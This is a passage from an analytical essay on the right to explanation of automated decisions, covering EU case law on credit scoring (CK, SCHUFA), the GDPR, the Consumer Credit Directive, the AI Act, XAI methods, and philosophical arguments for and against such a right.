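In 2022, the Vienna court referred the matter to the Court of Justice, which has the final say on what EU law means. In essence, the Vienna court asked how detailed the information must be, whether CK must be able to verify it, and what should happen if it contains trade secrets or other people's data.

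### The procedure and principles actually applied

The Court of Justice first compared the language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese words for "meaningful" suggest that the information should be useful, the Romanian word that it should be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish words that it should be important. The English and German words can also mean that it should be understandable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then reasoned that the information should help people use their rights under Article 22(3) to express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons. The Court therefore recognised "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced.

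The explanation must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The word "actually" requires the explanation to be faithful, so a plausible story would not be enough, such as the invented bank letter that gave a short time in a job as the reason. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting may have been true of the good score it sent to CK, but that would not explain a bad assessment sent to the phone operator. The Court held that if the two results did differ, the company must explain how it reached the one it sent to the operator.

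The Court held that disclosing the algorithm is not enough, because neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. Even with everything on the expert's list, which has the formula near the top, CK might therefore have understood little. A company may use an opaque model, but the Court also held that the model's complexity does not release the company from its duty to give CK an account of it that she can follow.

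The Court suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna judges could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Scorers have reason to like this suggestion, since a counterfactual is short and does not include the formula. But it is harder to reconcile with the Court's own standard. The invented bank could tell its refused applicant that she would have received the loan with an income of €40,000. A bank that ignored debt and required only an income of €40,000 would send her the same sentence. Because the statement is true of both banks, she cannot learn from it which procedure hers applied. The Court said only that the judges "could" find such a statement sufficient, and left open whether one counterfactual or several would do.

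The Court was less clear about how CK could verify the explanation. It pointed out that she has a separate right to see the personal data that the company holds on her and to make sure they are correct. But the explanation can be false even if the data are correct. To find out, CK would need something like the expert's list of comparable scores, and the Court left it to a regulator or judge to decide how much of such material she may see. She may therefore have to rely on somebody else to check whether she got the faithful explanation she has a right to.

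### When a score counts as a decision

The right to this explanation applies only to automated decisions, which Article 22 defines as those based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Credit scoring divides the work between two companies, and each could deny that it had made such a decision. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), a commentary on SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, the lawyer Beata Hubrig recounts that banks referred refused customers to SCHUFA, which replied that it only supplied a non-binding probability and that the bank decided.

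In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in a case about SCHUFA (C-634/21). It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it when deciding about a contract. CK's case had been on hold until then. In practice, a refused customer still cannot see how the bank used her score.

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, considered this difficulty in four judgments on 21 October 2026. Their reasoning is almost identical, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026). Each claimant had received a letter from SCHUFA in 2023 with a table of the scores it had sent to companies over the previous twelve months. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of these letters. The scores, meant to show how likely the recipient was to meet his obligations,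 ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent for enquiries from the same bank, and the letter did not explain the difference. It also gave him a "base score" of 20.22 per cent.

The Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to tell him how it weighted the criteria that most influenced his score, and to explain the score's *Aussagekraft*, roughly how much it indicates. It did not order SCHUFA to reveal the algorithm. SCHUFA appealed, and the Federal Court set aside the orders against it and sent all four cases back to Dresden.

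The judges found the terms "most strongly" and *Aussagekraft* too vague, and the claimants may now rewrite their requests. The Dresden court's more important error was to think it irrelevant whether the scores had really affected the claimants. The Federal Court held that the right exists only if a company relied decisively on a SCHUFA score when deciding whether to conclude, perform or end a contract.

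The Federal Court also made it much easier to prove that a score was decisive. A claimant has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or one affiliated with it, made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. Courts will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. The judges reasoned that the right would otherwise be worthless in practice, since none of the three parties involved has all the information. Six higher regional courts had demanded more proof. The Federal Court also rejected an argument based on banks' legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty does not show how much weight they actually give the score.

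The right to an explanation may not cover the base score. SCHUFA says that it calculates this score only to inform consumers and sends it to nobody else. If the Dresden court finds this to be true, no company can have relied on the score, and SCHUFA will not have to explain it to consumers under Article 15(1)(h).

Hubrig objects that the judgments turn a right to control one's own data into a way to limit damage afterwards. Someone who is about to look for a flat cannot ask how her score works until a landlord has refused her because of it. The objection is reasonable, because Article 15 is also meant to let people check whether a company processes their data lawfully, and they might well want to do so before anyone refuses them. The text requires information about the logic "at least" when there is an automated decision, which leaves some room for a wider duty. But the Federal Court's reading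 does fit the main purpose that the Court of Justice gave the right, which is to help people contest a decision, since there is no decision to contest before a refusal.

### What SCHUFA has to explain about its weighting

If the Dresden court finds that the scores were decisive, the letters from 2023 were not good enough. In them, SCHUFA rated each type of data, such as past payment defaults, recent credit activity and the length of a person's credit history, on a scale from "++" down to a minus sign. Pfitzer reports that SCHUFA must explain which criteria it uses for these ratings and how it weighs the types of data against each other. It must also address obvious questions, such as why the scores for one bank differed so widely. It does not have to provide a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation.

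"Weighting" can describe the scoring formula or one applicant's result. The invented bank could truthfully tell its refused applicant that debt carries more weight than income because the formula multiplies it by a larger number, which would help her assess the bank's rule. It could also truthfully say that her income did more than her debt to put her below a typical applicant, which would explain her own result. The duty to say how types of data weigh against each other seems closer to the first kind of statement, so a scorer that supplied only the second might not meet it. With an opaque model, the effect of one input can depend on all the others, so there may be no single weight to report.

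The Federal Court also held that the GDPR does not entitle people to information about the scientific soundness of a scoring model. An applicant may therefore learn that her short credit history counted heavily against her, but not whether a short history predicts missed payments well enough to justify this. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to challenge the rule itself and not just how it was applied to them. Legislators have considered closing it. In conference slides, Blasek (2025) lists information that scorers should provide, including the weighting of the most influential criteria and the *Aussagekraft* (informative value) of the scores, apparently from a draft German law that lapsed. A new German rule on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026.

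The judgments concern a scoring method that SCHUFA has since started to replace. According to Blasek, the old system used more than 250 criteria for six industry scores, and over 100 of them were partly hard to explain. According to Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* (2026), SCHUFA introduced its new method on 17 March 2026. The new score has twelve criteria. A duty to explain is much easier to meet with twelve criteria than with 250, so it gives companies a reason to choose simpler models. The duty may not have prompted SCHUFA's change, however, because SCHUFA dates its transparency campaign to 2022, before the first European ruling. The new score still draws complaints about its transparency, and the German consumer federation vzbv devoted a report to them, *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026).

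### Trade secrets and the interests behind them

SCHUFA had argued that explaining the weighting would reveal a protected algorithm. The Federal Court did not accept this as a general objection. It followed the Court of Justice in holding that even a genuine trade secret is not absolutely protected. Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known or easily accessible in the trade, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that relies on secrecy must now submit the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see.

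As a rule, Austrian law denied people access to their data if access would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court ruled that a country may not fix the outcome in advance, because the balance between access and secrecy depends on the case. The GDPR's recitals, which explain its purpose, say that access should not harm trade secrets, but that the result should not be "a refusal to provide all information".

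Applicants want to understand and correct a judgment that can affect one contract after another. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, and vzbv notes that opening a current account or signing a mobile phone contract regularly involves a credit check. Scorers want to keep competitors from copying their methods and to know in advance what they must disclose and which data they may use. Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital industry, supported a new scoring law because it wanted legal certainty, but complained that the draft did not provide it and criticized in particular an absolute ban on using address data.

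Lenders mainly need scores that predict well. Rijo reports that the German judgments describe SCHUFA's data as meant to protect lenders from losses. A lender loses nothing when a customer understands her score, unless she uses that knowledge to look safer than she is. The lender may still prefer that nobody know how heavily it relies on the score.

Third parties also have an interest, although they take no part in the dispute. The expert wanted to check CK's score against other people's, and those people gain nothing if a stranger sees their data. Under the Court's procedure, a judge can make the comparison and show CK only part of the records, or none of them.

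Regulators need full information to do their work. The GDPR lets them demand it from companies and binds their staff to professional secrecy. But applicants do not necessarily learn more when a regulator gets involved. In June 2020, the data protection commissioner of Hesse accepted SCHUFA's argument that revealing specific weights would make it lose competitive advantages. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that a court later sided with the claimant.

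The scorers' worry has some basis, since even short explanations can reveal a formula. The refused loan applicant would have succeeded with €10,000 more income or about €6,700 less debt. If she knows that the score is a weighted sum, she can work out from these two statements that debt weighs one and a half times as much as income. A score with many criteria would take far more statements to reconstruct, especially if the criteria interact. The danger therefore justifies examining particular disclosures, as the Court requires, but not blanket secrecy.

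Kasirzadeh's framework does not specify who should decide when stakeholders disagree. European law gives that decision to a judge or regulator, but it provides no measure of how much an applicant's understanding is worth compared with a company's secret, so they have to make a new value judgment in each case. The procedure is also slow, and few people would go through it over a phone contract for €10 a month, as CK did. She won her first ruling in October 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what the company had to explain to her.

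### Three rights to an explanation

Two newer EU laws add further rights. The Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026 and covers loans to consumers. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, classes credit scoring as high-risk. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) describes three layers of explanation in the Act. Providers must document how a high-risk system works, they must give its users instructions for interpreting the output, and deployers must explain certain decisions to the people affected. Only the last, in Article 86, gives an applicant a right to an explanation.

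| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The company responsible for the automated decision, which can be the scorer | The lender | The deployer |
| What triggers the right | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A deployer's decision based on a high-risk system's output, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
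| What the explanation covers | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences for the person | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |
| Related rights | Human intervention, expressing a view and contesting the decision, under Article 22(3) | Expressing a view and having the lender review the assessment and decision | None in Article 86 itself |

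The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive also differ in when their rights apply. If a loan officer at the invented bank reads the refused applicant's file and seriously considers her score alongside other evidence, the decision may no longer be solely automated, and the applicant could lose her right under the GDPR. She would keep her right under the directive, which only requires that the assessment involved automated processing.

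The directive would probably not have helped CK, because it generally excludes contracts for a continuing service that the customer pays for in instalments, such as an ordinary phone contract. The AI Act isn't limited to loans, but it does not cover systems that only execute rules written by people, so some simple scorecards could fall outside it. Its duty to explain falls on a deployer that takes the decision. If a scorer runs the system and a phone company decides, it may be unclear which of them must give the explanation. The SCHUFA ruling solved a similar problem for the GDPR.

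Article 86 may add little for loans, since it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Applicants may also have to wait for it, because the EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules but relies on their classification of systems as high-risk.

### Whether the methods fit the law

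None of the three laws specifies which XAI method a company should use. Sovrano and colleagues tried to match methods to the AI Act by rating ten of them from 1 to 5 on properties the Act might require. The table shows their ratings for SHAP, LIME and DiCE, which searches for counterfactuals.

| Property | SHAP | LIME | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes only inputs that influenced the output | 5 | 2 | 5 |
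| Omits no input that influenced it | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Covers the model's full rationale | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Gives similar explanations for similar cases | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Resists deliberate manipulation | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Uses few inputs | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Level of detail | 3 | 2 | 3 |

These ratings are informed opinions, not measurements. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers checked them against the literature and changed every one. The ratings compare methods only with each other, and the researchers warn that a good score does not prove legal compliance. Some ratings also look generous. SHAP's two 5s apply to exact calculations, but people often use approximations, which can be less faithful. Its 4 for resisting manipulation is hard to reconcile with experiments by Slack and colleagues, in which discriminatory models fooled both SHAP and LIME.

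DiCE's low rating for stability is a problem for the Court of Justice's suggestion to use counterfactuals. DiCE starts its search at random, so two applicants with nearly identical files can receive quite different advice, even if both pieces of advice are true of the model.

SHAP can show CK how much her address contributed to her score, but not why the phone operator required a higher score or whether an employee looked at her case. Article 86 requires an explanation of the main elements of the decision, and the German judgments depend on how heavily the bank relied on the score. A method that analyses only the model cannot recover these facts about the organisation. A company that wants to explain its decisions truthfully also has to record what its staff did with the scores.

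## A proposed moral right to explanation and the case against it

CK's legal right to an explanation depended on details such as who took the decision and how much of it was automated. Philosophers have asked whether people also have a moral right to explanations, which would exist even where no law recognises it and would give people grounds to criticise laws that do not protect it. Because a right places obligations on other people, defending this one requires more than showing that explanations are useful. The need for them must be serious enough to justify the burden on those who have to give them.

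### Vredenburgh's argument from self-advocacy

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) is an influential defence of a moral right to explanation. One of her examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers, partly to decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

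Vredenburgh adopts the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that rights limit what decision-makers may do. Such a limit has to protect a serious and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and come at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject. Her argument has four premises:

1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy" when they are subject to hierarchical institutions that they cannot avoid.
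2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

If all four are true, these institutions owe people explanations.

Informed self-advocacy consists of the abilities to have a say in the rules (representation), plan one's behaviour to fit them (agency), and challenge mistakes or unfair treatment (accountability). The refused loan applicant might object that the bank gives debt too much weight, pay off some of her debt before she applies again, or show that the bank recorded her debt wrongly. She can do none of these if she doesn't know the rule.

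The first premise covers only hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid. In a hierarchy, a few people have authority over the rest, and knowledge of how the institution works is scattered among its staff. People cannot avoid an institution if it has coercive power over them or controls goods they can hardly do without, such as jobs and credit. Vredenburgh argues that these institutions are legitimate and fair only if people can advocate for themselves. For example, a court should not punish people who had no opportunity to follow the law. Her second premise applies to bureaucracies as well as algorithms, and she illustrates it with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which Josef K. never learns what crime he is accused of.

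An opponent of the third premise could say that evidence of wrongdoing is easier to provide than an explanation and works just as well. Vredenburgh considers the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him after a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. He did this without an explanation, but Vredenburgh doubts that someone without a lawyer in the family would have done the same. Most people cannot tell from a bare fact that something is wrong. An applicant who learns that she was rejected because of her credit score probably doesn't know that employers use credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, or that they are a doubtful one. However, Behm's father needed only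 the test result, which also suggests that most people lack a lawyer rather than an explanation.

Vredenburgh has two kinds of explanation in mind. A "normative" explanation states the relevant rule and the main reasons for it. A "causal" explanation combines the rule with general facts about what tends to bring about the result the rule rewards, such as repaying a loan. The bank might tell the refused applicant that it counts debt heavily because indebted borrowers default more often, and that a steady income helps people to repay. Neither kind describes how the model processed the applicant's file, as most XAI explanations do. Vredenburgh likes causal explanations partly because they discourage gaming, such as moving a debt to a relative for a week to look like a safer borrower. People who follow a causal explanation actually become safer borrowers.

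Her fourth premise faces a dilemma. Simple explanations are cheap but may leave out what people need, while detailed ones are hard to understand unless the institution tailors them to each person, which would be very expensive. She answers that institutions should describe their rules in general terms and that people should have free access to experts who can help them use these descriptions.

General descriptions of an algorithm can be surprisingly effective in helping people correct its mistakes. The Australian government used an algorithm to detect welfare overpayments. It divided each person's yearly income evenly across the fortnights of the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second. The algorithm treats him as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so he seems to owe money for benefits he rightly received while out of work.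 Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing anything more about how the system had handled their case.

The experts would resemble caseworkers in a welfare office. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, people received notices that cited a "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to ask which form or signature was missing. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single claimant could.

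To explain opaque models, Vredenburgh relies on methods that build a simpler model with similar outputs. She concedes that some systems are too complex for this, and that a misleading simplification can give people an illusion of understanding. She would not allow institutions to use a system that imposes serious harms or decides about entitlements if people cannot find out how to comply with its rules. For a system that distributes benefits, she thinks a more abstract explanation may be enough, as long as everyone is equally well placed to use it.

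The fourth premise is the weakest. Vredenburgh thinks that explanations of algorithms are inexpensive to provide because the techniques exist, but an inexpensive explanation may be unfaithful to the algorithm, and the experiments on fairwashing show that a company can exploit this. Her argument supports publishing rules, giving reasons for them and paying for advocates more convincingly than it supports any XAI method. She also warns that someone who learns why she lost her benefits cannot get the decision overturned if there is no way to appeal.

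### Reciprocity and hermeneutic harm

*Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (Brand and Nannini, 2023) starts from duties instead of rights. It follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that anyone who makes a moral claim on another person appeals to an authority that binds them both. A business owner who demands that a bank judge her loan application on its merits has to accept that the bank employee could demand the same if they swapped roles. Both must be able to exchange reasons and imagine being in the other's position.

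An AI system cannot take part in such a relationship. It could never become a loan applicant, as a bank employee could, and it does not share the human vulnerabilities, such as mortality and insecurity, that affect how people justify what they do. The duty therefore remains with the people who use the system. If an employee approves whatever an opaque system recommends, the only reason she can give is that the AI recommended it, and Brand and Nannini think she is then acting as its instrument. If an explanation shows her which data supported the recommendation, she can adopt those reasons as her own or reject them.

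On this argument, the loan officer needs an explanation before the applicant does. On Durán and Formanek's view, a system's record of reliability could be reason enough for the officer to trust it, though the record would not explain the decision to the applicant. The argument is harder to apply when no employee looks at the case, because the explanation then has no operator to help. The duty might then fall on the people who set the lending rule, or the argument might count against automating the decision at all. Brand and Nannini also acknowledge that an operator needs truthful explanations and that researchers dispute whether post hoc methods provide them.

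Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden Risks*, describe a harm that can occur even when a decision is fair and correct. "Hermeneutic harm" is the emotional and psychological pain of being unable, for a long time, to make sense of an event in one's life. When an event conflicts with people's expectations, they usually revise either their understanding of the event or the expectations. If neither works, the distress can last. For example, Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was tortured and murdered in apartheid South Africa, told the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive."

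The examples involving AI are invented, and several are much milder. A highly qualified job applicant learns only that the hiring system weighs a huge number of data points and that nobody can say which ones. A business owner whose bank refuses her a loan receives a large data file that she can't interpret. In another version, a bank manager meets her, explains the refusal with reference to her documents, answers her objections and suggests other kinds of credit. Because the manager has treated her with respect, she may be able to accept the refusal even if she still considers the criteria unfair. Rebera and colleagues think that explanations from AI systems could do some of this but cannot yet meet all our expectations of how others should treat us.

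Some hermeneutic harm would remain even if every system were perfectly transparent. Rebera and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian because it calculates that braking would cause a pile-up. The pedestrian may fully understand the calculation but still be unable to accept that a machine made it about her.

Rebera and colleagues do not estimate how many refused applicants suffer this harm, so it is difficult to decide how much weight to give it. A more fundamental problem with basing a right to explanation on this harm is that a kind but false story about the refusal might relieve the business owner's distress. People can make sense of an event with any coherent account that fits their expectations, and Rebera and colleagues say that the account's truth is of secondary importance. But self-advocacy requires a true explanation, because someone who acts on a false one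 will change the wrong things or fail to notice that the bank made a mistake. Hermeneutic harm is a good reason to explain decisions respectfully, but the demand for faithful explanations needs a different justification.

### Whether algorithms face a double standard

Human decisions are often opaque too. A bank manager may not know why an applicant struck her as unreliable, and may think of a reason afterwards. Critics therefore worry that a right to explanation would hold algorithms to a higher standard than people. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, trace this worry to several philosophers, including Zerilli and colleagues (2019). If only algorithmic decisions had to be explained, a bank might return to human judgment that is less accurate and no fairer, because that judgment would need no explanation.

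Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that the right would require far more scrutiny of institutions than actuaries or bank managers ever faced. Banking, medicine, education, policing and social media would all need an overhaul. This difficulty means the case for the right has to be very strong, though she does not think it refutes the right.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject three versions of the right: a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason (the idea that citizens must be able to accept the grounds on which others exercise power over them), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that each version is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to achieve what its supporters want. They also see no good reason to demand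 more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in science policy. For example, a government may set limits on air pollution with a statistical model that few citizens could follow, and hardly anyone thinks it owes each of them an explanation of the model. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to discover that a decision about someone was unjustified, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

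Vredenburgh can answer the charge of inconsistency, because the right she proposes also applies to human bureaucracies. She points out that the law already demands explanations from people. In the UK, employers must give reasons for a dismissal if the employee asks. In the US, lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit, and government agencies must publish their reasons for a proposed rule before they invite comments. But covering every powerful bureaucracy makes the right more expensive, which strengthens Taylor's objection about the burden.

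Taylor cites Günther and Kasirzadeh, who argue instead that automated systems should be more transparent than people. One reason to agree is that a flawed credit score can harm people at many lenders, whereas a prejudiced bank manager harms the customers of one branch. Wide use also means that explaining each decision takes less work, since a scoring company can explain the same rule to everyone it affects.

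The point about rare cases is harder to answer. People who receive no explanation cannot tell whether theirs is one of the rare cases, so a right limited to those cases would be hard to use. Karlan and Kugelberg could reply that audits find unjustified decisions more efficiently. The study of health costs as a measure of medical need supports them, because the researchers found the problem by comparing thousands of patients. But audits are good at finding patterns, and there may be no pattern if a bank has entered one applicant's debt twice. The applicant is the person most likely to notice that error.

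### Missing reasons and lay readers

Taylor's other objections are about what explanations can contain. We can partly explain an event by identifying a difference maker, something without which the event would not have happened. Whether this is enough depends on what we want to know. Suppose a bank refuses someone a mortgage because she lacks a long loan history. Knowing this is enough if she only wants to improve her chances, but to judge whether the refusal was fair, she also has to know why the bank cares about loan history. A long history may be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it may simply be more common among wealthy people. The difference maker is the same in both cases, but the second reason is much less fair.

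Taylor argues that with complex models, it may not be possible to reliably identify which factors made a difference to a decision. She also argues that when we need reasons, an automated system has none to give, and compares asking it for reasons to asking a cloud why it rained on her. The company that uses the system does have reasons, but it often keeps them secret.

She therefore recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich or leads to racist judicial policies, that is sufficient reason to act, whatever the explanation. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think.

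Huang and Grote partly address the first problem. They cite work showing that counterfactual explanations do identify difference makers under certain conditions, and note that companies can produce these explanations cheaply without examining a model's internals.

The second problem seems less serious than Taylor suggests. Unlike a cloud, a bank has managers, and somebody there decided to include loan history and can say why. If the bank keeps the reason secret, a right to explanation could remove that obstacle. Vredenburgh's normative explanations would give precisely this kind of reason. Taylor's objection is much stronger for patterns that a neural network found by itself. If some combination of postcode and shopping habits lowers a score, nobody chose it, and the bank's only reason for using it may be that it predicts default. The bank would have to say so in an honest explanation, and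 the applicant might reasonably find that reason unacceptable.

Information about outcomes cannot fully replace explanations either. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well this information would protect fairness and autonomy. Refusal rates for different income groups can show that a bank's model disadvantages poor people, but a refused applicant cannot learn from them whether the bank should have given her the loan, or what she could do to get one.

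Another objection is that laypeople cannot use even accurate explanations. Grote and Paulo, as cited by Huang and Grote, argue that interpreting explanations of algorithms correctly takes both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which most people do not have. Even training may not be enough. In a 2024 study by Moreira Cunha and Diniz Junqueira Barbosa, people with advanced knowledge of mathematics and machine learning classified cases. Those who received SHAP explanations found them confusing and did no better than those who received none.

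Counterfactual explanations are easier to understand, since people learn between the ages of five and twelve to reason about how the past could have gone differently. But Huang and Grote doubt that such explanations usually give people enough information to contest a decision. Vredenburgh's free experts are a more complete answer, because the applicant doesn't have to understand the statistics if her advocate does. Huang and Grote describe a different division of labour for judging whether a model is reliable. As in science, experts check the model, and institutions assure the public that they have done so. That may justify the bank's use of the model, but an applicant it wrongly refused still needs an expert to argue her case.

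Some philosophers think that people are owed explanations but that self-advocacy alone cannot support this claim. For example, an applicant too ill to appeal or reapply still seems to deserve a reason, although she cannot use it. Huang and Grote report that both Dishaw and Grant et al. think the right needs a more basic foundation, while Lazar thinks self-advocacy needs to be combined with other concepts.

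Lazar, as Taylor summarises him, is mainly concerned with political power. He argues that automated systems intensify existing power relations, so the people who authorise this power must be able to find out whether it is used legitimately and with proper authority. Institutions therefore owe explanations to the public. This makes the objection about lay readers much weaker, because journalists and researchers can examine an explanation on everyone's behalf. But a public explanation of the system might contain nothing about the applicant's own case. Dishaw's view suits her better, since he holds that a justification must convey the reasons for the particular decision. That again raises Taylor's question of whether such reasons exist when the model found the pattern by itself. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base the right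 on trust instead. They deny that informed consent is complete once someone has agreed to the use of her data, especially because companies may later use the data for something else.

### Robbins's case against post hoc explanations

Robbins (2025) argues in *When is Explainable AI Useful?* that post hoc explanations have no ethical value. His argument depends on whether anyone can verify the output. A biopsy shows whether a mole is cancerous. When the Go program AlphaGo made its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, people thought it strange, but later play showed that it was brilliant. Nobody can verify in this way that a hiring system chose the best candidate, because even if the new employee does well, another applicant might have done better.

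Robbins argues that if users can verify an output, checking it gives them all the control they need, and an explanation adds nothing of ethical value. If they can't verify it, they have to evaluate the considerations that led to it, which post hoc methods cannot reliably reveal. He compares a post hoc explanation to a translation from a language that nobody can read. He also compares it to asking outsiders to guess why a company's hiring committee chose someone, based on the applications and the result, without letting them speak to the committee.

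Robbins grants that explanations can be useful for research. If a model detects skin cancer well, an explanation might highlight a feature that doctors had never connected with the disease. It does not matter much if the explanation is imperfect, because researchers can test the idea.

The first half of the argument assumes too quickly that people check what they can check. A doctor will biopsy a mole that the system classifies as cancerous, but may not biopsy one that it classifies as harmless. If the system is wrong about the second mole, the patient isn't helped by the fact that the doctor could have done a biopsy.

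The comparison with translation is also too pessimistic. Researchers can check an explanation against the model with erasure tests, which provide some evidence, though not proof, that it is faithful.

Robbins's best point is that a model can find proxies for race even though banks leave race out of their models. He accepts that a user could reject a loan decision if an explanation showed that race had influenced it, but the proxies may include combinations of features that nobody would recognise. An explanation that mentions nothing objectionable therefore cannot prove that a decision was fair. Explanations can still be useful when they do reveal a proxy, as in the fictional letter that listed an all-female college among the reasons for rejecting an applicant.

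He advises avoiding opaque models whenever a decision has to be interpretable. Vredenburgh values explanations much more than he does, but she reaches a similar conclusion about decisions that impose serious harms. Both could oppose using an opaque model to cut someone's welfare benefits.

### Court rulings: legitimacy or pacification?

A study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin shows why the debate's assumption so far, that explanations serve the people who receive them, needs checking. According to ResponseSource's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (10 November 2026), the researchers asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, a second received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third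 received none. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable ("cognitive trust") | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process ("affective trust") | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Both kinds of explanation raised trust and made people less inclined to appeal, although on average they still leaned slightly towards appealing. The researchers found that explanations increased trust by making the process seem fairer. People's feeling that the court respected them accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, said that explanations signal that the court respects people's need to understand the process and the decision.

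This fits what Rebera and colleagues claim about respect, and it is useful to courts that want people to accept their rulings. It may also benefit the people themselves, if the explanations helped them see that the ruling was sound. But the same results could mean the explanations pacified them, so that they accepted rulings they should have challenged. This possibility should be taken seriously because, in the bar exam experiment, accurate but unhelpful information made people trust a discriminatory model more.

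Average trust and average intention to appeal cannot settle the question. Suppose 1,000 people lose in court, 200 of them wrongly, and an appeal always corrects a wrong ruling. Without explanations, half of each group appeals, for a total of 500 appeals. With explanations, the total falls to 400, but those 400 could include more or fewer of the people who lost wrongly.

| | Appeals against wrong rulings | Appeals against correct rulings | Share of appeals that succeed | Wrong rulings that stand |
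|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 100 | 400 | 20% | 100 |
| Explanations that inform | 160 | 240 | 40% | 40 |
| Explanations that pacify | 80 | 320 | 20% | 120 |

The court receives 100 fewer appeals whether its explanations inform people or pacify them. More of those who were wronged appeal if the explanations inform them, but pacifying explanations leave 20 more wrong rulings in place than no explanations would.

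An experiment could distinguish these effects by giving some participants a sound ruling and others a ruling with an error that the explanation reveals. Informative explanations should reduce appeals against the sound ruling but not the flawed one. Another group could receive a polite text of the same length with no information about the case. If this reduced appeals just as much, the reduction would be due to courtesy rather than information.

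*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons to let people contest a ruling: it corrects errors, and it respects their dignity. If explanations pacify people, courts will correct fewer errors. People may still feel respected, but a court does not respect them if it gives them an empty explanation so that they won't appeal. Courts could check whether explanations pacify people by having independent judges review a random sample of unappealed rulings, issued with and without explanations, and count the errors.

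## Advice to a refused loan applicant: change yourself or contest the decision

Explanations and advice that make people less likely to appeal do little harm if the decision was right. A bank that tells a refused applicant how to qualify next time offers her recourse, the ability to change a future decision by changing something about herself or her situation. If the refusal was a mistake, she needs contestability, the ability to challenge the decision and have it reversed. Many researchers have hoped that counterfactual explanations would provide both, but recourse and contestability require different information.

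### How a method finds the nearest approval

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell describe an ideal counterfactual as one that changes a person's data as little as possible while producing a different result. Let x be the applicant's data, f the model that scores her and t the score she needs. The method looks for the alternative x′ that

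minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ t

where d is the distance between the two.

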